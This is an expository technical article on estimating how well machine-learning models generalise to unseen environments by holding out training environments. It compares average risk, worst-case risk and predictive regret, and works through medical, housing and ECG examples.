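# Estimating out-of-distribution generalisation by holding out training environments

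## What is being estimated when the environment is unseen?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. The difference often arises because the new data come from another place, such as a hospital with a different scanner or a wildlife camera in another forest. People want to know how well a model will do in such a place before they use it there, but they have no data from the place to test it on. A common approach is to train on all but one of the available sources and test on the remaining one, which stands in for the unseen source.

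Suppose a classifier labels small patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal. Its training patches come from four hospitals, and a fifth wants to use it. The Camelyon17 task in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built around real distribution shifts, provides data for testing this case, with patches from five hospitals and separate hospitals for training and testing.

The usual test would be to pool the four hospitals' patches, shuffle them, train on 80 per cent and compute the error rate on the other 20. Because of the shuffle, the held-back patches follow the same mixture of hospitals as the training patches, so their error rate is a good estimate of the average error at those four hospitals, weighted by each one's share of the patches. That average does not include the fifth hospital. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial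 on test design, that repeating the split a hundred times only gives a steadier estimate of the wrong quantity.

Accuracy can be much lower in an unseen environment than on held-back data from the training environments. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a network trained on three of the Camelyon17 hospitals had an accuracy of 0.966 on held-back patches from those three, but 0.787 and 0.673 at the two hospitals left out of training.

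Part of the reason is that a model can learn to recognise the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. But on the two training systems separately, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733. The pooled score was higher than either because pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from one system and 1.2 per cent of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from these two systems. Recognising the hospital can raise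 the score on a random split, since every hospital in the test portion is also in the training portion. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) gives the same reason for holding out whole sites in a study of brain scans from 19 sites.

### Environments, risk and the two parts of a model

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital. Many papers say "domain" for the same thing. Write $P^e$ for the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ in environment $e$, and $\ell$ for a loss that measures how wrong one prediction is. The risk of a model $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

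$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

A deployment environment is one in which somebody will use the model but from which no training data exist. Domain generalisation is the task of learning, from several training environments, a model meant to work in unseen ones. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on sorting cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier fitted to past patients did not carry over to new ones, and collecting fresh data from each new patient was impractical. The task differs from domain adaptation, where at least some unlabelled inputs from the target environment are available.

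Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores the environment labels, pools all the training data and looks for the model with the smallest average loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) objects that pooling and shuffling the data throws away useful information. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 per cent in another's, that difference is evidence that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, but it is no longer visible once the photographs are shuffled together.

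Their alternative needs a split of the model into two parts. A representation $\phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a predictor $w$ turns the features into an output, so that the whole model is $w\circ\phi$. In a neural network $w$ is typically the last layer and $\phi$ everything before it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every training environment at once:

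$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R^e(w'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The key constraint is that, given the features, refitting $w$ to the data from any one of hospitals A, B, C and D would not improve it for that hospital.

Arjovsky (2019) gives a simple example in the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. Let $X_1$ be a standard normal variable, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus standard normal noise, and let $X_2$ be $\beta_e Y$ plus standard normal noise, where $\beta_e$ differs between environments. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, given two training environments with $\beta_e=10$ and $\beta_e=20$. Within one environment the best prediction is $(X_1+\beta_e X_2)/(1+\beta_e^2)$. Its weights depend on $\beta_e$, so no single predictor on both features is optimal in both environments.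 If the representation keeps only $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in every environment and the constraint holds, but the squared error is 1, compared with about 0.01 for the best prediction at $\beta_e=10$.

A related check on a finished classifier is to compare its calibration across environments. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) considers all patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85 per cent of them are ill at one hospital and 95 per cent at another, the features behind that 0.9 relate to illness differently at the two hospitals, and the relationship could differ again at a third. The version of IRM used in practice relaxes the original formula, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that it can miss invariances even in very simple problems and perform worse than ERM.

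### Average risk, worst risk and regret

The question "How well will a model do at an unseen hospital?" has at least three answers, because it does not specify how to combine the model's performance across the many unseen hospitals.

One can take the average. Suppose that training and deployment environments are both draws from some environment distribution $Q$, for instance the population of hospitals that might buy the product. The target is then $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]$. Or one can take the worst case over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments, $\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(f)$. Or one can allow for the fact that some environments are harder than others, and subtract from the risk in each environment the lowest risk that any model of the same kind could reach there. That difference is the regret, and the largest regret over the set is the worst-case regret:

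$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Big[R^e(f)-\min_{g}R^e(g)\Big].$$

Which model is best can depend on which of these quantities we estimate. The table gives invented error rates, in per cent, for three models at four hospitals. Hospital 4 has a poor scanner, and even a model trained there would be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

| | Hosp. 1 | Hosp. 2 | Hosp. 3 | Hosp. 4 | Average | Worst | Worst-case regret |
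|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | | | |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 16 | 22 | **12** | 22 | 12 |
| Model B | 13 | 13 | 13 | 21 | 15 | **21** | 9 |
| Model C | 11 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 14.5 | 25 | **7** |

Model A has the lowest average, B the lowest worst error and C the lowest worst-case regret.

Which column matters depends on the decision. A firm that will install one model at hundreds of hospitals, and can offset losses at some with gains at others, needs the average. A regulator deciding whether a device may be sold to any hospital needs the worst risk, since good results at hospital 1 don't help patients at hospital 4. Regret is useful to a hospital deciding whether to gather its own labelled data and train its own model. If its error rate is 25 per cent and the lowest achievable is 20, it has little to gain, but it has a lot to gain if its error rate is 16 per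 cent and could be 4.

Estimating the average requires a distribution over environments, but Arjovsky notes that prior knowledge about which environments are likely seldom comes in that form. If the environments are random draws and nothing more is known about them, ERM is asymptotically as good as any method for the average. With the worst case, one noisy environment can decide the whole comparison, as the table shows. Regret avoids this problem but requires knowing the best attainable risk, which nobody can measure at a hospital without data.

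A held-out training environment still has data on which to train a predictor for comparison. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, use this to define predictive regret as the loss in a held-out environment of a predictor trained without it, minus the loss there of the best predictor trained on it. Online regret, by contrast, is the total loss over a sequence of environments minus that of the best single predictor chosen in hindsight. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021) proposes it for models that adapt as new environments arrive.

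Researchers are not always careful about which quantity they want to estimate. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) state the standard objective of domain generalisation as the worst risk over unseen environments, but Zhou and colleagues describe the usual benchmark score as an average over the held-out environments. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

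### The leave-one-environment-out procedure

With $n$ training environments and a training recipe whose every setting is already fixed, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Decide what will be new at deployment, and make that the environment. For a new hospital, hold out hospitals. For a new patient at a known hospital, hold out patients.
2. Set aside all the data from one environment.
3. Train on the other $n-1$. Anything learned from data, including the means used to normalise the images and any selection of features, must come from these $n-1$ alone.
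4. Compute the loss on the environment set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each environment has been the one left out. This gives $n$ losses.
6. Combine them according to the target: their mean for the average risk, or their maximum as a first look at the worst.
7. Retrain with the same settings on all $n$ environments, and deploy that model.

The cost is $n$ training runs for the estimate and one for the final model, so five runs for four hospitals.

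Step 6 can be done by pooling patches or by averaging over hospitals. Suppose one hospital supplies 9,000 patches and another 1,000, and the model's error is 5 per cent on the first and 25 per cent on the second when each is held out. Pooling the patches gives an error of 7 per cent, while averaging the two hospitals' errors gives 15 per cent. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting both under separate labels when group sizes differ. The 15 per cent figure is the relevant one for a randomly drawn new hospital, because each hospital is one draw however many patches it supplies.

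Because of step 7, the model that goes into use has not been tested. The $n$ losses come from $n$ other models, each trained on one environment fewer. One would expect the final model to do somewhat better for having seen more variety, but the procedure does not check this. The final retraining produces no new performance estimate, as Baygin and colleagues stress, so the earlier held-out losses have to serve as the estimate.

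A poor score can also have more than one explanation. In the brain-scan study, a model fitted to 18 sites predicted how much people at the nineteenth moved in the scanner. A failure there could mean that the relationship does not exist, or only that the nineteenth site has a different baseline level of movement. The study therefore treats a negative result as evidence against a pooled model that works at new sites, but does not conclude that the relationship is absent within every site.

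### The outer loop and the inner loop

So far, every setting has been fixed in advance. In practice, someone has to choose settings such as the learning rate, the strength of any penalty and when to stop training, and holding out environments is one way to choose them. The literature therefore uses "leave one domain out" both for estimating generalisation to unseen environments and for choosing settings.

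The outer loop is for reporting. A benchmark's designers hide one environment, allow a method to use the others in any way, and score the resulting model on the hidden one. They repeat this for each environment in turn. The hidden environment stands in for deployment, so no decision about the model may depend on it.

The inner loop chooses a setting using only the environments that remain after the outer loop has hidden one. For each candidate setting, it leaves out each remaining environment in turn and averages the held-out scores, then picks the setting with the best average. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes both loops in DomainBed, software for comparing methods on equal terms. The outer loop hides every environment of a dataset in turn, and 20 random settings are tried for each method and hidden environment. The paper considers the inner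 loop as one of three ways to choose among these settings. The others are training-environment validation, which uses spare examples from the training environments, and test-environment selection, which uses the hidden environment and so is unavailable before a real deployment.

For four hospitals A, B, C and D and 20 candidate settings, the nesting looks like this.

| Hidden by the outer loop | Inner runs for each setting (train → test) | Inner runs for 20 settings | Retrain with the chosen setting, test on the hidden hospital | Total |
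|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BC → D, BD → C, CD → B | 60 | BCD → A | 61 |
| B | AC → D, AD → C, CD → A | 60 | ACD → B | 61 |
| C | AB → D, AD → B, BD → A | 60 | ABD → C | 61 |
| D | AB → C, AC → B, BC → A | 60 | ABC → D | 61 |

That makes 244 runs. In general, $n$ environments and $m$ settings require $n\,[(n-1)m+1]$ runs. The four rows may well end up with four different settings, which is legitimate because the outer loop evaluates the whole procedure of choosing a setting and training with it.

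The model to deploy is trained separately from these 244. One repeats the selection step with all four hospitals, which takes $4\times 20=80$ runs, and then trains the winner on all the data, bringing the total to 325. A team that needs only a model, and not an estimate of how good it is, can skip the outer loop and stop at 81. The number of runs grows quickly with more methods, datasets and repetitions. The first DomainBed study, with nine methods, seven datasets and three repetitions of everything, required training 45,900 networks.

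The table also shows that the number of training hospitals differs between stages. The inner loop compares settings on models trained at two hospitals, the outer loop scores models trained at three, and the deployed model is trained at four. A penalty that helps a model trained at two hospitals may be too strong for one trained at four.

Using the same loop to choose settings and to estimate performance makes the estimate too optimistic. If someone tries 20 settings and reports the best leave-one-environment-out average, they are reporting the highest of 20 noisy scores, which is high partly by luck. A different mistake is to split each hospital's data between training and validation in the inner loop. The inner scores then favour settings that help a model recognise its hospitals, even if the outer loop holds out whole hospitals. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute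 bacterial and viral infections* shows this second effect in data from 18 clinical studies, which the outer loop divided into three groups. When the inner loop used ordinary k-fold cross-validation, which rotates over $k$ portions of the data, scores were substantially lower on the outer groups than in the inner loop. The drop was much smaller when the inner loop left out one study at a time.

### The assumption behind the estimate

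Holding out hospital D is informative about a fifth hospital only if the fifth differs from the four in roughly the way that the four differ from one another. Jin and colleagues take as their premise that new environments show variability similar to that of the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat training and test environments as draws from one distribution over environments, with expected performance under that distribution as the goal. This sampling assumption applies directly to average risk but is less useful for worst-case risk, because the loss at a fifth hospital could exceed the largest of the four held-out losses.

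Arjovsky's small example shows how much the estimate's accuracy depends on this assumption. With unlimited data, an ordinary least squares model that uses both features has a squared error of 0.50 at $\beta_e=10$ when trained at $\beta_e=20$, and 1.95 at 20 when trained at 10, so the leave-one-environment-out estimate is about 1.23. After retraining on both environments, the model's squared error is about 0.04 in a new environment with $\beta_e=15$, far below the estimate. At $\beta_e=-200$, a value Arjovsky uses to illustrate a catastrophic test environment, it is about 277. The estimate is 1.23 in both cases because it depends only on the two training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call assumptions of this kind untestable, and they are right when only training data is available. Whether −200 is possible depends on how $X_2$ arises, which someone who knows the hospitals or the molecules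 has to judge.

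## Why measure regret rather than error in a held-out environment?

A model can have a high error at a held-out hospital for two reasons. It may rely on patterns from the other hospitals that do not hold there, or the hospital's data may be so noisy that even a model trained on that data would often be wrong. Predictive regret separates the two effects by subtracting the loss of a model trained on the hospital's own data from the loss of the model being tested.

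### Definition

Jin and colleagues hold the representation $\phi$ fixed and compare two predictors that use its features. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the class of allowed predictors, for instance all linear functions of the features, and let $L^e(w\circ\phi)$ be the average loss over the $n_e$ labelled examples from environment $e$. The predictive regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}^e(\phi)=L^e(w_{-e}\circ\phi)-L^e(w_e\circ\phi),$$

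$$w_{-e}\in\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\sum_{k\neq e}n_k L^k(w\circ\phi),\qquad w_e\in\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}L^e(w\circ\phi).$$

The predictor $w_{-e}$ is trained only on the other environments and has the lowest total loss over them. The oracle predictor $w_e$ has the lowest loss on $e$. Jin and colleagues use total losses throughout, but average losses make a hospital with 9,000 patches comparable to one with 1,000.

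The predictor that goes into use is trained on all the environments, so it is neither of the two that regret compares. This makes regret a property of the representation $\phi$, and it can therefore also serve as a penalty when training $\phi$. Jin and colleagues use it this way and train $\phi$ on every environment, including $e$. To estimate performance in an unseen environment, the leave-one-environment-out procedure must learn $\phi$, and anything else it learns from data, without using $e$.

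Regret defined this way cannot be negative. Since $w_e$ minimises the loss on $e$ over $\mathcal{W}$, and $w_{-e}$ is also in $\mathcal{W}$, we have $L^e(w_e\circ\phi)\le L^e(w_{-e}\circ\phi)$. The regret is zero exactly when $w_{-e}$ also minimises the loss on $e$, in which case refitting the predictor to the hospital's own data would not lower its loss on them.

The proof requires both losses to use the same examples, both predictors to come from the same class, and $w_e$ to be a true minimiser. These conditions often fail in practice. Training may stop before reaching the minimum, and on new patients an oracle trained on 50 cases can easily do worse than a predictor trained on 30,000 cases from elsewhere. The estimated regret is then negative, a sign that the hospital has too little data to improve on the imported predictor.

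### What the subtraction removes

Suppose the held-out error is 0.30 in environment A and 0.15 in environment B. A's labels are unreliable, so even the best predictor would have an error of 0.25 there. B's labels are clean, and the best predictor would have an error of only 0.02. Although A has the higher error, B has the higher regret, which is the error in excess of the best predictor's (0.13 against 0.05), so local training data could prevent more errors in B.

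For squared error in linear regression, the two parts separate exactly. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, write the risk of a coefficient vector $\theta$ in environment $e$ as

$$R^e(\theta)=(\theta-\beta_e)^\top\Sigma_e(\theta-\beta_e)+\sigma_e^2,$$

where $\beta_e$ is the best coefficient vector for that environment, $\Sigma_e=\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ describes the spread of the inputs there, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the squared error that remains at $\beta_e$. The minimum over $\theta$ is $\sigma_e^2$, so regret is the first term alone. If $\sigma_e^2$ is the same everywhere, error and regret rank the environments identically. Regret still depends on the inputs, however. With a single input, doubling its standard deviation quadruples the regret for the same gap between $\theta$ and $\beta_e$.

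Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, argue that this makes regret more comparable than risk across environments with unequal noise. They use an example with two sources of numbers to show how one noisy environment can decide a worst-case comparison. Source 1 always produces 0.1, and source 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of both means, with squared error as the loss.

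| Estimate | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Worst error | Regret, source 1 | Regret, source 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is off by 0.2 for both sources, while 0.6 is off by 0.5 for source 1. Worst-case error still favours 0.6. Source 2 is the worst case for both candidates because it has a variance of 0.25, which no estimate can reduce, and 0.6 is closer to its mean. The much larger difference between the candidates at source 1 does not affect the choice. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes regret as what remains after subtracting the "intrinsic difficulty" of each distribution.

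When we measure loss by error rate, regret still depends partly on noise. Suppose that random mistakes flip a fraction $\rho$ of the labels, that the oracle predicts every unflipped label correctly, and that $w_{-e}$ disagrees with the oracle on a fraction $d$ of cases. The error rate of $w_{-e}$ is then $\rho+(1-2\rho)d$, and its regret is $(1-2\rho)d$, so noise shrinks the regret. If flipped labels account for all the unavoidable error in A and B, the predictor disagrees with the oracle on 10 per cent of cases at A and 13.5 per cent at B. These rates are much closer together than the regrets of 0.05 and 0.13.

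How much the choice between error and regret matters in real data depends on how unequal the noise is. Mo and colleagues fitted linear models to the time until graft failure or death for 41,799 kidney recipients at 100 US transplant centres, minimising either the pooled error, the worst error at any centre or the worst regret at any centre. On reserved patients from the same centres, all the models had a similar worst-case regret, with the pooled model doing slightly better than the others. As the researchers added more artificial noise to the outcomes at one centre, worst-case regret rose much faster for the model that minimised worst-case error than for the others.

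### When raw error is the better measure

A wrong diagnosis at A harms the patient just as much even if a locally trained model would probably have made the same mistake. When the user bears the whole loss, A is the worse place to use the model, and an error of 0.30 may be reason enough not to use it there. Low regret does not rule this out, since regret can be zero at a hospital where no model works.

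Choosing a model by its worst-case regret can also lead to a poor compromise. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two environments, in which model 3 has an error of 0.51 in environment 1.

| | Error, env. 1 | Error, env. 2 | Worst error | Regret, env. 1 | Regret, env. 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
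| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | **0.51** | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Regret favours model 2, although it is only 0.01 better than model 3 in environment 1 and is 0.50 worse in environment 2. Agarwal and Zhang consider model 3 arguably the right choice. The problem arises because regret in environment 1 is measured against model 1, which has zero error there but fails completely in environment 2. They warn that this can happen in real applications when the best model differs greatly between environments, possibly because of overfitting.

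An experiment on California house prices provides some evidence that a user who cares about raw error should also optimise raw error. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, divided the state's 25 largest counties into five groups, held out one group at a time and trained on the other 20 counties. One version of their random forest minimised the worst squared error over the training counties, and another minimised the worst regret. The table gives the largest squared error in any of the five held-out counties.

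| Held-out group | Ordinary random forest | Trained on worst error | Trained on worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | **1.180** | 1.452 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | **0.403** |
| III | 0.765 | **0.586** | 0.946 |
| IV | 0.785 | **0.758** | 0.839 |
| V | 0.508 | **0.490** | 0.546 |

The forest trained to minimise worst-case error did best in four of the five groups. This is weak evidence, because all five groups come from one dataset and the score is itself a worst-case error, which favours that forest. But the result does show that lower regret in the training counties does not always mean lower error in new ones.

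The remedy for high error also depends on the regret. If regret is low, a new predictor on the same features would hardly help, so better labels or more informative inputs are needed. If regret is high, data from the new environment or from a wider range of training environments could help.

### Estimating the oracle's loss

The examples so far took the lowest attainable error as given. In practice it has to be estimated from the held-out environment's labelled data, and the definition above evaluates the oracle on the same examples used to train it. The oracle partly fits the noise in those examples, so its loss is lower on them than on new ones, which makes the estimated regret too high.

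In linear regression, if the linear model is correct, an oracle with $p$ weights fitted to $n$ training examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$ has an expected loss of $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$ on those examples. Regret is then too high by $\sigma^2 p/n$ on average, so the subtraction leaves in some of the noise it was supposed to remove, and leaves in more for noisier environments. At the smallest transplant centre in the kidney study, with 110 training patients and about a dozen inputs, the formula gives an excess of roughly a tenth of the noise variance. At the largest centre, the excess is about 1 per cent.

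When $p$ reaches $n$, the oracle can fit its examples perfectly, so its loss is zero and the regret equals the held-out loss. In the example above, the regrets of A and B would be 0.30 and 0.15, the same as their raw errors. Large neural networks can often fit their training data perfectly, so retraining a whole network as the oracle could make the subtraction pointless. Jin and colleagues retrain only the small predictor that takes the features as input, which is a two-layer network for molecules and a linear function for proteins.

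Very small environments have the same problem even with a simple predictor. In a toxicity dataset that Jin and colleagues use, each natural environment is a scaffold, the core structure of a molecule. There are 1,600 scaffolds, and 75 per cent of them occur in only one molecule. An oracle trained on a single molecule will usually fit it perfectly. For the basic version of their method, Jin and colleagues group the scaffolds into two large environments, but for a different reason. With one molecule per environment, a model would treat any difference between two molecules as a difference between scaffolds.

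One remedy is to split the held-out environment's data, train the oracle on one half and score both predictors on the other. Cross-fitting makes better use of the data. It divides the examples into, say, five parts, trains an oracle on four, scores it on the fifth and rotates until every example has a score from an oracle trained without it. All patches from one patient must go into the same part, or the oracle's loss will again be too low.

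The split oracle has fewer training examples, so it falls short of the best predictor in the class. This introduces the opposite bias. Zhang and colleagues show that with an imperfect oracle $\hat w_e$ in place of the best predictor, the expected estimate is too low by exactly the amount by which the risk of $\hat w_e$ exceeds the minimum. The two biases bracket the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{w}L^e(w\circ\phi)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{w}R^e(w\circ\phi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[R^e(\hat w_e\circ\phi)\big].$$

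The first inequality holds because the predictor that best fits a sample has a loss on that sample no higher than any other predictor's, including the one that is best for the whole environment. The second holds because no trained predictor can have a risk below the minimum. On average, then, the true regret lies between the estimate without a split and the cross-fitted one, so both are worth reporting.

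The next table gives the size of each bias for a linear oracle with 50 weights, a noise variance of 1 and normally distributed inputs.

| Labelled examples in the environment | No split: too high by | Two halves: too low by | Five-part cross-fitting: too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With 200 examples, both remedies do more harm than the original problem. A penalty on large weights would help the split oracle, but no split can make up for having too few examples. Zhang and colleagues describe a training procedure that avoids reusing data. For each of $m$ distributions, it uses $T$ examples to train an oracle, $T$ new ones to score it and $T$ more to train the shared model, so $3mT$ in all. For five hospitals and $T=1{,}000$, that is 15,000 labelled examples. They add that the scoring stage is optional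 for training, because the procedure can compare the shared model with the oracle directly.

Random forests offer a solution that takes less computation. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, so the forest can predict every example using only the trees whose resamples did not include it. Freni and colleagues used these "out-of-bag" predictions to measure each forest's error within its own county, then applied each county's forest to every other county. The errors within counties were fairly low and similar, but forests trained on any other county had high errors in Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo. Comparing the two sets of errors shows that the problem in those three counties was poor transfer rather than noise, which the transferred forests' errors alone could not have shown.

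Benchmark designers face the same difficulty when they measure how much accuracy a model loses in a new environment. *WILDS* compares each model's score after the shift with its score in a setting without a shift. That setting varies by dataset because practical constraints often ruled out the ideal comparison. A common shortcut is to use accuracy on held-back data from the training environments. The fall in accuracy on tissue patches from unseen hospitals is measured this way, so part of it may reflect slides that are harder to classify.

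Even after a split, both predictors should be scored on the same examples, because much of the chance variation then cancels. With 200 test patients at A and two predictors that disagree on 10 per cent of them, the standard error of the regret is about 0.022, compared with 0.045 if each predictor had its own 200 patients. Agarwal and Zhang make the related point that, for squared error, regret varies much less than risk from sample to sample, and they use this to prove stronger guarantees.

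### Regret depends on the yardstick

Regret is low when $w_{-e}$ is good, but also when the oracle is bad. Arjovsky's example from the previous section shows both cases. In that example, $X_1$ is the stable feature and the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ changes with $\beta_e$. The table gives results for linear predictors trained at $\beta_e=20$ and tested at $\beta_e=10$, with unlimited data.

| Features kept | Held-out error | Error of an oracle on the same features | Predictive regret | Regret against the best linear model on both inputs |
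|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $X_1$ only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 |
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.99 |

A representation that discards all information has zero regret, because the oracle has no information to use either. Predictive regret is therefore the same for the stable feature $X_1$ as for no features at all, whereas the held-out error differs. For this reason, Jin and colleagues add regret to the ordinary training loss rather than minimising it alone.

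The last column compares each predictor with the best linear model on the raw inputs, which reverses the ranking. Keeping only $X_1$ now looks worse than keeping both features, because the comparison model can use the value of $\beta_e$ in the held-out environment. Regret with $\phi$ fixed measures whether the relation between the features and the outcome has changed, while regret with the whole model free to vary measures how much a locally trained model could gain. A hospital deciding whether to train its own model needs the second version, with a comparison model that it could build from its own data.

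Regret depends on the choice of class, even when the inputs stay the same. Agarwal and Zhang define regret within a class that may not contain the best possible predictor. In their example with two sources, the class contains only 0.3 and 0.6. If it contained every number, the worst-case regret of 0.3 would rise from 0.03 to 0.04 and that of 0.6 from 0.21 to 0.25. The predictor 0.3 would still have the lower regret, but a richer class can change the order, as the last column of the table above shows.

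Subtracting the loss of a fixed baseline, such as a predictor that always outputs zero, cancels the noise without the need to train an oracle. But the result depends on how predictable the outcome is in each environment, and Mo and colleagues point out that the method is only as good as its baseline. If the inputs don't help predict the outcome in one environment, a linear model trained to do well against the zero baseline in every environment predicts zero everywhere. In all five groups of counties in the California data, the forest trained against this baseline had a higher worst-case error than the forest trained on regret.

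## How accurate is an estimate from a few held-out environments?

The average loss or regret over a few held-out environments can be a biased estimate, and it depends heavily on which environments happen to be available. One can calculate both the bias and this variation exactly in a very simple example.

Suppose three environments have mean outcomes of 0, 1 and 5, and each has enough examples that we know its mean exactly. The model has no input features, so it predicts the same number $c$ for every example, and the loss is squared error. The best constant for an environment is its own mean $\mu_e$, so predicting $c$ there has a regret of $(c-\mu_e)^2$, however noisy the individual outcomes are. We weight the environments equally in training.

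| Environment mean | Prediction from the other two | Held-out regret | Prediction from all three | Regret of that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.25 | 2 | 9 |
| **Average** | | **10.5** | | **4.67** |

The deployed model predicts 2. Its regret in a fourth environment could be close to 10.5, close to 4.67, or neither.

### Bias

Let the environment means be independent draws from a distribution with variance $V$, and let $N$ be the number of training environments. The prediction from all of them is their average $\bar\mu$, and the prediction without environment $e$ is the average $\bar\mu_{-e}$ of the other $N-1$. The expected regrets are then

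$$\begin{aligned}
\text{in sample:}\quad & \mathbb{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2 = V\,\frac{N-1}{N},\\
\text{held out:}\quad & \mathbb{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu_{-e})^2 = V+\frac{V}{N-1}=V\,\frac{N}{N-1},\\
\text{new environment:}\quad & \mathbb{E}(\mu_{\text{new}}-\bar\mu)^2 = V+\frac{V}{N}=V\,\frac{N+1}{N}.
\end{aligned}$$

In the last two lines, $V$ comes from the environment we are predicting, and the other term comes from the error in the average used as the prediction. In sample, the two are not independent because the average $\bar\mu$ includes $\mu_e$. This brings $\bar\mu$ closer to $\mu_e$ and makes the regret smaller.

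The usual estimate of $V$ from the three means is $(4+1+9)/2=7$, so the expected regret in a fourth environment is $7\times 4/3=9.33$. The held-out average of 10.5 is one eighth too high because each held-out prediction uses two environments, while the final prediction uses three. The in-sample average of 4.67 is half the expected regret. With ten environments, the held-out average would be 1 per cent too high and the in-sample average 18 per cent too low.

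The held-out average is too high because, in this example, an extra training environment always helps. With some learning methods it can hurt, as it can with least squares when the number of examples is close to the number of weights. The bias can also change sign if the training environments resemble one another more than they resemble the new one. Suppose the three training hospitals are in one country and share a shift in their means with variance $S$, while the new hospital is in another country with its own independent shift of the same variance. The shared shift cancels when we predict one training hospital from the other two, but the regret at the new hospital rises by $2S$. With $V=7$, the held-out average is too low once $S$ exceeds 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08 between the training hospitals' means.

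Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested such estimates on real electrocardiograms in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They combined 103,438 recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside each source in turn as the test source and used the other four to estimate the AUC on it, once by splitting the pooled recordings at random into four parts and once by leaving out one source at a time. Both estimates were for the same final model. The table gives the estimated AUC minus the actual AUC, each averaged over the diagnostic labels.

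| Model | Shuffled: mean error | Shuffled: standard deviation | Sources left out: mean error | Sources left out: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Shuffling made the estimates too high for every model. Leinonen and colleagues expected that leaving out sources would make them slightly too low, for the same reason as in the three-environment example. They add that more folds cannot easily remove this bias, because each fold would need a new source. With sources left out, only the transformer's mean error is noticeably below zero, but five test sources are too few to detect a small bias. The residual network's mean error, for example, has a standard error of about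 0.06.

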